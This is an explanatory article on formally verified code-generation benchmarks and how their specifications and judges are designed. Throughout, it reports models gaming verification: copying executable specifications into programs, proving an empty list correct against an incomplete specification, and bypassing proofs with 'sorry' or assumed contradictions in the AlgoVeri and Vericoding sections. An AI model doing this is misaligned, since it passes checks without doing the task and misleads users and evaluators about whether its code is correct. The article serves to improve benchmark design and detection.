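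The scores don't show whether any model took the shortcut. Between them, nine models solved 30 of the 62 tasks in Dafny, 8 in Lean and 3 in Verus, although Bursuc and colleagues allowed ten attempts instead of the usual five. The large-number tasks were the hardest group in both Dafny and Verus. The drop from the other groups was much steeper in Verus, as one would expect if models had relied on the conversion, but they may have found the ordinary solutions harder to verify there. The Lean figure is even weaker evidence, because in 49 of the 62 Lean files the fixed part contains a definition whose body is the placeholder `sorry`.

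An author could remove `str2int` from the specification by describing the carries instead. If a, b and r are the digits of the inputs and the output, padded with zeros, the postcondition could require a list of carries c with c₀ = 0 and, at every position i,

aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = rᵢ + 2cᵢ₊₁.

This specification rules out the conversion, but it describes the school method step by step and is harder to recognise as addition. The version with `str2int` is the better specification, and an author who wants digit-by-digit arithmetic has to ask for it separately.

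### A missing clause

A functional specification such as result = sort(xs) may define the wrong function, but it always accepts exactly one result. A relational specification accepts everything its clauses fail to exclude, so its author can easily leave out something important. Bursuc and colleagues print an example that came to Vericoding from CLEVER. The task is to sort a list and remove duplicates, and the specification requires that:

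- x is in the result if and only if x is in the input *and* x occurs exactly once in the result, for every x;
- the result is sorted.

A model returned the empty list for every input and proved it correct. No x is in an empty result, and no x occurs in it exactly once, so both sides of the first clause are false for every x and the clause holds. The specification accepts any selection of the input's values that is sorted and has no repeats. The example test in the file has an input with six different values, so 2⁶ = 64 results satisfy the specification, and only one is right. The specification should have stated separately that the result has the same members as the input and that none of them occurs twice.

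The incomplete specification allowed a program even simpler than a copy, so this model didn't need to copy anything. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successful answers for each language and source, and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. These figures cover only solved tasks, where weak specifications are probably overrepresented because they are easier to satisfy.

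Zhao and colleagues use formal checks to look for such mistakes. They divide a specification into clauses and prove in Lean that each clause is satisfiable, so it doesn't contradict itself, and necessary, so dropping it would admit unintended results. For sorting, dropping the permutation clause would admit any sorted list, such as 1, 2, 3 for the input 9, 8, 7. They run these checks only on representative hard tasks, including maximum flow, and rely mainly on experts for the rest.

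The checks detect contradictory or superfluous clauses, but not missing ones. The faulty specification for removing duplicates would pass both checks. Each of its two clauses can be satisfied, and both are necessary, because without the first the result could be any sorted list, and without the second it could be out of order. Yet together they accept the empty list. The first check also tests each clause separately, so it would accept "result > 5" alongside "result < 3". A verified solution would rule out such a conflict, but AlgoVeri's hardest tasks are the least likely to have a verified solution.

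A redundant clause may do no harm. AlgoVeri's Dafny specification for the longest increasing subsequence requires the result to be at least 0, even though another clause already requires it to be the length of some valid list, which cannot be negative.

### Measuring how much a specification allows

A more direct test is whether two different results can satisfy the same specification for the same input. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks this for Dafny methods and produces evidence that anyone can recheck. For an input x, let A(x) be the set of outputs that the postcondition accepts. The specification is *strong* if A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted input, and *weak* if A(x) has more than one member for some permitted input.

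To prove that a specification is strong, the tool writes a small method that calls the original program twice on the same input and asserts that the results are equal. When Dafny verifies a call, it uses only the called method's contract, not its body. If Dafny proves the assertion, the postcondition alone must determine the result.

AlgoVeri's specification for the longest increasing subsequence would pass this test. If it accepts both r₁ and r₂ for the same list, then some valid list of positions has length r₁ and none is longer than r₂, so r₁ ≤ r₂. The same argument with r₁ and r₂ swapped gives r₂ ≤ r₁, so r₁ = r₂. Dafny might need a hint or two to find this proof, but the proof is far shorter than that of any program for the task.

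To show that a specification is weak, the tool looks for a second program that Dafny also verifies, along with an input on which the two programs give different results. It makes small changes to the original program, keeps the versions that still verify, and runs them on generated inputs. One of the methods Silva and colleagues tested computes how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is higher than a given distance. The postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. The tool replaced the entire body with "result := 0", which Dafny verified. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. The specification was labelled strong in the benchmark it came from.

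Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 verified methods from two existing benchmarks. It settled 91.3% of them automatically. A language-model agent and some manual work settled the rest, and the same checker had to accept every piece of evidence. Of the specifications, 3,323 were weak and 587 were strong. These results contradicted the source benchmark's label for 16.3% of the methods. One benchmark labels whole files, so the comparison is most reliable for files that contain a single method. Of the 359 specifications in such files that were labeled strong, 252 were weak. Human annotators labeled the other benchmark more accurately, but they marked 19 of its 218 specifications as strong when they were weak.

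Many of these weaknesses were crude. Replacing the whole body with default values alone exposed 68.7% of the 431 weak specifications in one sample. Benchmark authors could run this test on their own specifications with very little effort. It would catch Vericoding's Dafny version of the longest increasing subsequence.

Strength doesn't measure leakage, however. The postcondition result = fib(n) is strong because it accepts exactly one number for each n, but it also contains the whole program. An author who aimed only for strength could turn every specification into an executable function. A strong specification can also define the wrong result, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's postcondition for the circle-counting problem did. Silva and colleagues also distinguish a unique result from the intended one, and found one specification in the human-labelled benchmark that was strong but didn't match its description.

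A good relational specification can also be weak by this definition. Vericoding's addition task accepts answers with extra zeros, and many pairings solve the Codeforces problem about numbers without common divisors. A task author could change the final comparison, for example by requiring that two accepted lists of digits represent the same number. The pairing problem has no obvious comparison of this kind, because its solutions have nothing in common except that they meet the condition. The author then has to examine the second program that the tool finds and judge whether its answer is also correct or the specification is missing a clause.

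## Restricting the implementation, and what it did to scores

CLEVER and AlgoVeri change the specification so that it contains less of the program. WybeCoder, by Gloeckle and colleagues, instead leaves executable functions in the specification and restricts the programs that a model may return. If the answer has to be a loop, a model can still read the specification's function but can't submit it.

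### Functional leakage

Besides copying, the restriction has to cover computation done outside the Velvet program. Velvet programs can call any pure Lean function, so a model can write the whole computation as an ordinary Lean function and use the Velvet program only to return the result. Gloeckle and colleagues found a lot of this functional leakage in their first experiments.

It can happen even when the specification doesn't leak. Their example is the VERINA task `basic_33`, where a model wrapped a functional solution that it had not taken from the specification. A simpler example, invented here, is to find the largest number in a list that starts with `first` and continues with `rest`:

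```
def largest (best : Int) : List Int → Int
  | [] => best
  | x :: xs => largest (max best x) xs

method maxOf (first : Int) (rest : List Int) return (result : Int)
  ensures result ∈ first :: rest
  ensures ∀ x, x ∈ first :: rest → x ≤ result
  do
    return largest first rest
```

The specification is relational. It requires the result to be in the list and nothing in the list to be larger. This gives the model no function to copy, so it had to write `largest` itself and prove it correct by induction on the list. But the program has no loop or mutable variable, so the model didn't have to find an invariant. If the benchmark is meant to test the ability to write verified imperative code, this answer shows no more of that ability than a copy would.

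### WybeCoder's rules

The prompt that Gloeckle and colleagues give their models includes rules against copying the specification as the implementation. Any part of a program whose running time grows with the input is its *core*, and the model must write the core with mutable variables, loops and explicit updates. Functional expressions may appear in executable code only if they take constant time. The expressions the prompt lists are arithmetic, comparisons, simple conditionals, basic operations on tuples and reading a single array element.

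The rules therefore forbid `map`, `fold`, `filter` and similar functions that go through a whole collection, as well as library calls that sort, merge or reverse one. They also forbid recursive helpers that go through the data. A model might move the work into a helper and call it from a short imperative procedure, so the prompt applies the same rules to every helper that contributes significantly to the running time. The function `largest` above breaks this rule.

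Loop invariants and ghost variables are exempt because they only describe what the program has done so far. The prompt's example is the invariant that a running sum equals the fold over the elements already visited. The exemption is needed because an invariant has to connect the loop to the specification, which may be written with a fold. Under the prompt's rules, ghost code still must not carry out the algorithm itself.

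The VERINA task `advanced_23` is to decide whether an integer n is a power of two. The specification defines a recursive function `pow` and requires the program to return true exactly when n is positive and pow(2, x) = n for some natural number x. Without the rules, a model could write one line that tests every exponent from 0 to n with Lean's function `any`. GPT-5 instead wrote a loop that starts with p = 1 and i = 0, then doubles p and adds one to i on each pass. It used `pow` only in the loop invariants, which are that p equals pow(2, i) and that all earlier powers are smaller than n.

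The loop stops when p is at least n or when i reaches n. GPT-5 added the limit on i to make termination easy to prove, since n − i gets smaller with every pass. But because of the limit, GPT-5 also had to prove that p is at least n when the loop stops because i has reached n. This follows because 2ⁿ is never smaller than n, which GPT-5 proved as a separate lemma, along with the fact that a larger exponent never gives a smaller power. After the loop, every earlier power is below n and every later one is above p, so n is a power of two exactly when p = n. The executable function in the specification was useful here only for stating the proof.

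### What the rules still allow

Gloeckle and colleagues argue that the rules prevent specification leakage as well as functional leakage, because their specifications are functional. This is true only if computing the answer takes more than constant time. If a postcondition requires the result to equal x + y, the program `return x + y` satisfies every rule.

The same can happen with a less obvious formula. In the task `basic_43`, the program must add the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers. For n = 2, the answer is 1⁴ + 3⁴ = 82. The postcondition is

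15 · result = n(2n + 1)(7 + 24n³ − 12n² − 14n).

A model could copy the right-hand side and divide it by 15, which the rules allow because it takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The proof would have to show that the right-hand side is always divisible by 15, which a model can do by checking the 15 possible remainders of n. It would also have to show that the subtractions never go below zero, because the task uses natural numbers. GPT-5 instead wrote a loop whose invariant uses a factored version of the formula, and it needed an 82-line proof to connect the two versions.

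A model can also derive a loop and its invariant from a specification, as it can with the fold in `basic_57`. It still has to prove that the invariant holds, but it doesn't have to come up with an algorithm.

The rules set no requirement for speed either. Gloeckle and colleagues list naive brute-force searches, such as trying every pair of elements, among the tasks that the models solved consistently. As a next step, they suggest verification that accounts for running time.

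Even so, the restriction makes the difficulty of the algorithm matter again. Under WybeCoder's rules, models did well on constant-time formulas and single passes through a list, but rarely solved tasks that needed dynamic programming or many changes to an array. They verified selection sort, bubble sort and insertion sort, but verified heapsort only after people had divided it into three procedures and written a specification for each. Proving these procedures took 357 separate agents running Claude Opus 4.5. Without the rules, a model could have called Lean's library function for sorting in one line.

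### A drop of 23 points

Gloeckle and colleagues enforced the restriction on VERINA and measured the effect. They used GPT-5 in a set-up called *subgoal decomposition*, which turns each open part of a proof into a separate theorem and gives it to its own agent. An agent can request a change to the program or its invariants if its theorem appears unprovable. The system then keeps the finished proofs that still apply after the change.

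Without a guard against functional leakage, GPT-5 solved 142 of 189 tasks (75.1%) at pass@64, which counts a task as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds. Each attempt had up to eight turns. When Gloeckle and colleagues added a language model to judge whether each verified program was imperative, the score fell to 98 tasks (51.9%). For comparison, improvements to other parts of the prompt raised GPT-5's score by about five points in a different set-up.

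Two effects besides copying made GPT-5's drop larger, so the 23.2% figure is not the share of its answers that it copied from the specification. The judge rejects functions the model invented, such as `largest`, as well as copied ones. The restricted task is also harder, and a model may fail it because it can't prove a loop correct, even if its earlier program copied nothing from the specification.

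The drop excludes tasks where GPT-5 copied the specification in the unguarded run but could write a verified loop when it had to. For example, if it had copied 60 answers and could write verified loops for 40 of those tasks, copying would account for only 20 of the 44 lost tasks. The number of copied answers could therefore be lower or higher than 44, and finding it would require comparing the 142 unguarded programs with their specifications.

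The drop shows that rules about a program's form can change a benchmark score more than many differences between models do. A VERINA score is hard to interpret without knowing which programs counted as solutions.

### AlgoVeri's judge

AlgoVeri instead restricts the choice of algorithm. Once the verifier has accepted a program, an LLM judge checks which algorithm it uses. Zhao and colleagues call the judge a sanity check and report scores before and after it. The table converts some of their percentages into numbers of tasks, out of 77. The first number in each pair is how many answers the verifier accepted, and the second is how many of those the judge also accepted.

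| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 38 → 33 | 11 → 9 | 18 → 9 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 43 → 31 | 20 → 19 | 7 → 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34 → 22 | 10 → 8 | 20 → 11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 → 23 | 10 → 10 | 5 → 5 |
| Devstral-2-123B | 26 → 14 | 11 → 10 | 5 → 5 |

GPT-5.3 Codex was allowed eight rounds of repair and Gemini-3 Flash 15, while the other three models were allowed ten runs of 15 rounds each.

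Gemini-3 Flash fell from 55.84% to 40.26% in Dafny, and GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 23.38% to 11.69% in Lean. The judge also changed how models compared. Devstral and Qwen had almost the same number of verified answers in Dafny before judging, but afterward Qwen had 23 and Devstral had 14.

Zhao and colleagues found two reasons why verified programs fail the judge. Some models used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. One task involves union-find, a data structure that tracks which elements belong to the same group. Each element points towards a representative of its group, and *path compression* shortens these chains of pointers to speed up later searches. A program without path compression gives the same answers and can satisfy the same specification. Other models bypassed the proof, for example with Lean's `sorry` or by assuming a contradiction in Dafny.

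The gap between the two scores combines these causes, although a union-find program without path compression is correct but slower, while an answer that assumes a contradiction proves nothing about the program. Neither has to involve copying, and AlgoVeri's specifications were written to leave little to copy. The gap is therefore evidence that models often meet a specification without following the rest of the request, rather than a measure of leakage.

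### Searching for bypasses

Bursuc and colleagues handle proof bypasses separately, in the script that checks Vericoding answers. The script searches for different patterns in each language. Some, such as `sorry`, were already well known, and the researchers added others after seeing how models cheated in their experiments.

A script like this takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can find only tricks that someone has thought of. Searching for forbidden words also can't detect a copied specification, because a call to `fib` is ordinary code. Forbidding the names of all functions in the specification would stop the verbatim call, but a model could retype the function under another name. The ban would also block harmless uses, such as calling a specification's test for whether a list is sorted.

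Bursuc and colleagues report overall Vericoding success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, using this kind of check with no restriction on style. Lean scored lower than Verus even though running code can call the specification's functions in Lean but not in Verus. This suggests that for the models of 2025, the difficulty of writing Lean proofs affected scores more than the ability to call those functions. The languages have different tasks and proof methods, so the comparison can't show how much copying took place.

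### Asking for efficient programs

A more recent system, *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026), restricts programs by their efficiency. In it, a coordinating agent directs a team of language-model agents that write Lean programs and proofs. A coder agent writes the program, and another agent judges it before the others try to prove it correct.

The coder's instructions rank correctness first, efficiency second and ease of proof last. Correctness includes using any algorithm the task requests. If the task doesn't name one, the coder should choose a suitable standard algorithm and avoid unnecessary work. The coder must not make the program slower just to simplify its proof. This rule addresses one reason for copying a specification, which is that the slow program is often easier to verify. The program must also be computable, which rules out definitions marked `noncomputable`.

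The judge runs the program on a small set of inputs and checks the outputs against the formal postcondition. It must reject a needlessly slow program or a brute-force search even if all the outputs are correct.

These instructions and WybeCoder's rules would treat the same answers differently:

| Answer | WybeCoder's rules | Maestro's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient fold copied from the specification | reject | accept |
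| Naive recursive Fibonacci function | reject | reject |
| Constant-time formula copied from the specification | accept | accept |
| Loop that tries every candidate when a faster standard algorithm exists | accept | reject |

WybeCoder's rules require a certain style and Maestro's require a reasonable running time, but neither set addresses where the program came from. Maestro's rules are better for a user who wants useful software, since an efficient fold is fine for that purpose, while WybeCoder's are better for testing whether a model can verify loops. Testing whether a model can devise an algorithm requires a specification that doesn't contain one, whichever rules apply to the program.

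### How far to trust a judge

With an LLM judge, a score no longer depends only on a proof that anyone can recheck. Another evaluator using a different judge might score the same programs differently.

In WybeCoder, a mistake by the judge can't make an incorrect program count as correct, because the program also needs a valid proof. The judge can only be wrong about whether the program is imperative. The risk is greater in AlgoVeri, where the answers rejected by the judge include some that bypassed the proof. If the judge overlooks a `sorry`, a program with no proof may count as fully successful. A script could remove most of these answers first, so that the judge only has to assess the algorithm.

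There is little evidence that the judges are accurate. Gloeckle and colleagues report that they reviewed the programs manually and found them properly imperative. Reviewing accepted programs can reveal wrong acceptances but not wrong rejections. If the judges rejected many good programs, the fall from 75.1% to 51.9% would overstate the effect of the rules.

Results from related tasks give some reason for caution. In Verus-SpecGym, GPT-5.3-Codex missed about a quarter of its own faulty specifications. After a language model had checked Vericoding's translations, Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample by hand and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some of these were bad translations, and others were already incomplete in the original. Recognising a fold is probably easier than finding a missing clause, so a judge of style may do better than these examples suggest.

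Some decisions about style are difficult too. Reading the length of an array takes constant time, but computing the length of a linked list requires traversing it, so whether a program that calls `xs.length` obeys WybeCoder's rules can depend on the type of `xs`. The judge also has to decide whether a helper contributes "significantly" to the running time.

Repeated attempts make a wrong acceptance more likely. Suppose a model returns a disguised functional program every time, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of such programs. The chance that at least one is accepted rises from 2% with one attempt to 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, with 64 independent attempts. Real attempts at the same task are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but a judge adequate for single answers can still be too lenient for pass@64. Repeated attempts also make wrong rejections matter less, because a model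 that can write a good program will usually write another one.

A benchmark could enforce much of WybeCoder's restriction mechanically. Its authors could list the constant-time operations that running code may use, and a program could reject any answer that calls something else. This would make the result reproducible and, if the list also excluded recursion, catch a retyped recursive function. The authors would have to maintain the list, and the program would sometimes reject a harmless function they had forgotten to include. Whether code implements union-find with path compression is harder to check mechanically, so AlgoVeri would still need a judge or a human reader.

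Li and colleagues describe a case in which the judge missed an error. One AlgoVeri task asks for the push–relabel algorithm, which computes a maximum flow. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both wrote the standard version, which passed all the judge's tests. But the task's specification treats a connection that appears twice in the network differently from the textbook definition, so the standard algorithm gives the wrong result for such networks. The agents discovered this only when they couldn't finish the proof. One of them found a network on which the program failed, and Opus 5's program was then repaired and proved correct. The proof exposed this error because it affected correctness, but would not have revealed a violation of style or efficiency that the judge had missed.

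### Reading the VERINA scores

Published VERINA scores have risen from about a fifth of the tasks to all of them, but they measure different things.

| Result | Score | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 | 22.2% | proofs |
| Harmonic's Aristotle, December 2025 | 96.8% | described as proof generation |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in WybeCoder, 2026 | 74.1% | imperative programs with proofs, and disproofs |
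| Four coding agents, October 2026 | 100% | programs with proofs |

The figure for o4-mini comes from VERINA's proof task, in which the model receives a finished program and only has to prove it correct. The model can't copy the specification because it doesn't write the program. The exact test conditions are unclear because Gloeckle and colleagues describe the 22.2% in one place as a result on the harder part of VERINA and in another as a result for proofs in general with 64 attempts. They also cite a test from January 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 10% with 16 rounds of refinement.

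The company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle solved 183 of the 189 tasks (96.8%). Gloeckle and colleagues object that Harmonic didn't control for specification leakage and that they couldn't examine the answers, so they consider it unclear how far the result reflects progress in writing code. Their objection is reasonable if Aristotle wrote the programs. But Aristotle may have been given the programs, since the title under which Zhao and colleagues cite Harmonic's announcement describes the achievement as "proof generation". If so, it had no opportunity to copy the specifications, and the score doesn't measure its ability to write code.

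The 96.8% also can't consist entirely of correct programs. According to Gloeckle and colleagues, Harmonic proved that 23 of VERINA's reference programs were incorrect. If the task was to verify the reference programs, at most 166 of them, or 87.8%, could have had a valid proof. The remaining successes must have been disproofs or come from corrected tasks. If all 23 disproofs counted as successes, Aristotle proved 160 programs correct.

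WybeCoder's best result needs a similar adjustment. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 74.1%, or 140 tasks, in 16 independent attempts of up to 32 turns each. This includes 12 tasks where Opus proved that no program could meet the specification, because for some permitted input the postcondition rejects every output. Opus had to identify these impossible tasks itself. It wrote and verified programs for the other 128 tasks, or 67.7% of the benchmark. On CLEVER's problems, where Gloeckle and colleagues corrected impossible specifications instead of counting disproofs, Opus reached 62.1%.

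WybeCoder's models had to write the programs, and the programs had to be imperative, so its score of 74.1% against Harmonic's 96.8% doesn't mean it is the weaker system. Of the scores in the table, only WybeCoder's comes with an explicit check against wrapped functions. It is therefore the best evidence about verified loops, although it depends on the judge.

By October 2026, VERINA no longer distinguished between the strongest systems. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as ordinary coding agents, without Maestro's team of agents. Given the specification, each model had one run per task to write both the program and the proof. All four solved all 189 tasks. Maestro also solved all of them with these models, and 188 with the older GPT-5.4. IDS, a competing system, had solved 176 in Dafny with GPT-5.4.

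These perfect scores conflict with WybeCoder's 12 disproofs, since no program can satisfy an impossible specification. Either someone had corrected the specifications by then, or the translation into Velvet had made them impossible. Either way, the two groups used different versions of the tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable.

Li and colleagues conclude that programs and proofs at this level no longer challenge current agents. VERINA scores alone can't establish this, because some of the benchmark's specifications contain the program. Only Maestro's own coder and judge were given the instruction to write efficient code, so it doesn't explain what the four ordinary agents did. But the same four agents also solved 69 to 71 of AlgoVeri's 77 tasks in Lean, where there is much less to copy. GPT-5.3 Codex had only 18 verified answers there before the judge removed half of them. Some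 of the newer answers may use simpler algorithms than the tasks requested, but copied specifications can hardly explain an increase of this size. The agents could probably solve most of VERINA without copying, although their perfect score doesn't show how often they did.
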